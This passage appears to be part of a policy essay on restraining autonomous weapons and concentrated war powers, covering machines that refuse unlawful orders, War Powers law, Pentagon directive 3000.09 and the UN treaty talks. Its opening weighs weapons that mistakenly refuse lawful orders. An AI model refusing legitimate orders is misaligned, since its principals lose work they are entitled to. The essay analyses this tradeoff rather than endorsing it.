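Commanders would object that a machine might refuse lawful orders in the middle of a battle. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a machine refuses 99% of unlawful orders but also 1% of lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would refuse 99 unlawful ones and 9,999 lawful ones, so commanders would soon want to switch off its ability to refuse.

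Human armies reduce this problem by setting a high threshold for refusing orders. American soldiers are expected to presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* discusses several thresholds for robots. A robot might refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, or also orders that breach a country's rules of engagement, or even immoral orders. A broader duty to refuse would cause more mistaken refusals.

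Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then deal with an uprising. The rule would not affect foreign wars, and it would require less legal reasoning from the machines. But Forethought would still allow the weapons to be used at home against foreign invaders, and a leader might describe protesters as foreign invaders.

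People also disagree about what the law requires. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, the blogger inrearkansas gives the extreme example of the United States stationing autonomous drones in every country, with orders to attack the country's leader if the drones judge this to be in American interests. The blogger thinks this should be illegal but expects government lawyers could make a serious argument that it is legal, partly because courts rarely enforce limits on a president's war powers.

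O'Keefe and colleagues consider having machines predict what a court would decide, but courts never rule on many of the rules that bind a president. The president's lawyers can also issue interpretations that bind the rest of the executive branch, and it is unclear whether Congress could require machines to reject them. If the machines accepted these interpretations, a president could use a legal memo to change the rules they followed. If they followed the courts, a single judge might be able to redirect the whole force. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having panels of randomly chosen judges decide such cases. They also warn that machines that faithfully follow a dictatorship's laws could become tools of repression.

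Law-following machines would work best against orders that hardly any lawyer would defend, such as an order to arrest the legislature. They would do much less to stop a war of aggression for which the government had prepared a legal case. Congress would probably have to require these limits, because an AI company cannot safely add them by itself: the appeals court in the Anthropic dispute accepted that the Pentagon could treat possible refusals as a security risk.

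### Laws that count force rather than troops

In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its campaign in Libya did not count as hostilities because it posed no real danger to Americans. The Trump administration made the same argument about its boat strikes in 2025. That September, American forces began to destroy boats in the Caribbean that the government said were carrying drugs. They later extended the attacks to the Pacific, and had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. When the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution ran out in November, the administration said the law did not apply because drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

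In 2021, three senators, a Democrat, a Republican and an independent, proposed a law that would have closed this gap, but it did not pass. Their National Security Powers Act defined hostilities as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, including force used remotely or intermittently. It would have shortened the 60-day limit to 20 days and then cut off funding automatically unless Congress approved the operation.

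The automatic cut-off would change who has to win a vote. At present Congress can order a president to stop fighting, but he can veto the order, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. He can therefore continue with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. President Trump vetoed such measures on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. With an automatic cut-off, the president would need a majority in both chambers to keep fighting. He could still claim that the law did not apply, and courts have been reluctant to intervene. For example, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit that ten members of Congress brought over Libya.

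A war-powers law that requires legislators to vote on a war would replace only part of the lost check. The vote would give them an opportunity to object but would not give them a reason to. With no soldiers' deaths to answer for, they may approve the war readily or avoid debating it.

Congress can also refuse to fund a war. It cut off money for the American bombing of Cambodia from August 1973, when hardly any Americans were dying there. Robots would weaken this power, because soldiers need pay every month but stored robots need little money until the fighting starts. A president could use machines that an earlier Congress had bought. To prevent this, Congress could limit how many armed machines the military owns, as it already sets the number of people in each service every year. The limit would have to cover civilian drones that the military could quickly arm, as well as ammunition.

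Recent American laws rely more on reporting than on limits. The defence act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and the act for 2026 requires it to tell Congress when it waives its own rules on them. Legislators can learn from these reports that a robot force is growing, but the reports do not stop it. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills, but one person could still authorise an attack by thousands of machines.

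### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive aims mainly to prevent malfunctions and attacks on the wrong targets.

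Pentagon leaders wrote this policy and can change it. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update it. People still disagree on what an autonomous weapon is. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the policy's definitions rather than replacing them.

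The Pentagon's thinking about targets has already moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes guidance from April 2026 that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Both statements could be true, since the guidance concerns the future and the official was describing current practice.

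### The United Nations and the treaty talks

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. Its introduction mentions the danger that these weapons could lower the threshold for conflict, which is close to the argument that robots make aggression easier. But General Assembly resolutions on weapons are recommendations, and this one set no limits. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025), a 2025 resolution that 156 states supported in committee called for work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation".

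The detailed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of an agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (December 2025) would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and would ban using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. It also calls for human judgement and control suited to the situation, a way to deactivate the weapons, and limits on what they target, where and how long they operate, and how many attacks they make.

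The draft also calls for a "responsible chain of command and control". This requirement comes closest to addressing concentrated power, but a responsible chain of command can still end with one person who controls every machine. GGE on LAWS included no limit on how many weapons one person may command.

Repression at home is mostly outside the talks as well. The convention covers civil wars for states that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but it expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that used robots against protesters might violate human rights law, but it would not normally violate a new agreement under this convention.

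| Text | Legal force | Limit on one person's command | Rule on use at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive of 2023 | Binds the department, which can change it | None | None specific to home use |
| General Assembly resolutions | Recommendations | None | None |
| Draft elements of December 2025 | None | None | Civil war only |

The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chairman's summary, in a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers the same subjects and does not mention concentrated command or repression. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards.

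The convention's Review Conference in November had to decide what to do with this text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

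On 21 November the members agreed to spend two years developing an agreement, but did not decide whether it would be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the experts can recommend a binding protocol. It also quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the missed opportunity and noted that in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

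Countries that want stricter rules could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A binding treaty on autonomous weapons might also lose members when they felt most threatened. A treaty modelled on the present draft could protect civilians from unreliable weapons, but a leader who followed it could still start a war with an army that nobody else could stop.

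### Bringing back the draft

Congressman Charles Rangel proposed restoring the American draft in 2003, as the invasion of Iraq approached. He argued that leaders would be more cautious about war if their own families might have to fight. The House rejected his bill 402 to 2 in 2004, and Rangel himself voted against it to protest how House leaders had handled it. Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have restored conscription since 2015 to defend themselves against Russia rather than to restrain their own governments.

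The evidence only partly supports Rangel's argument. The Vietnam draft lottery led many of the men who risked being drafted to oppose the war, but comparisons between countries have linked conscription with more use of force.

Robots would weaken the argument further. If machines did most of the fighting, conscripts would repair or steer them from relatively safe places, and their families would have less to fear. A government could deliberately put conscripts in danger to make itself more cautious, but some would die for no military purpose, and a leader could avoid exposing them by sending machines first.

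A draft might do more to prevent repression, because protesters expect conscripts to be less willing to shoot. But conscripts who only repaired robots would have little chance to refuse an order to fire. A legislature could require that conscripts, chosen by lottery for short terms, give some of the approvals needed to use armed machines at home. A leader would then find it harder to fill those positions with loyalists than if career officers held them. No country has tested such a system, and frightened 19-year-olds might approve whatever their commanders asked.
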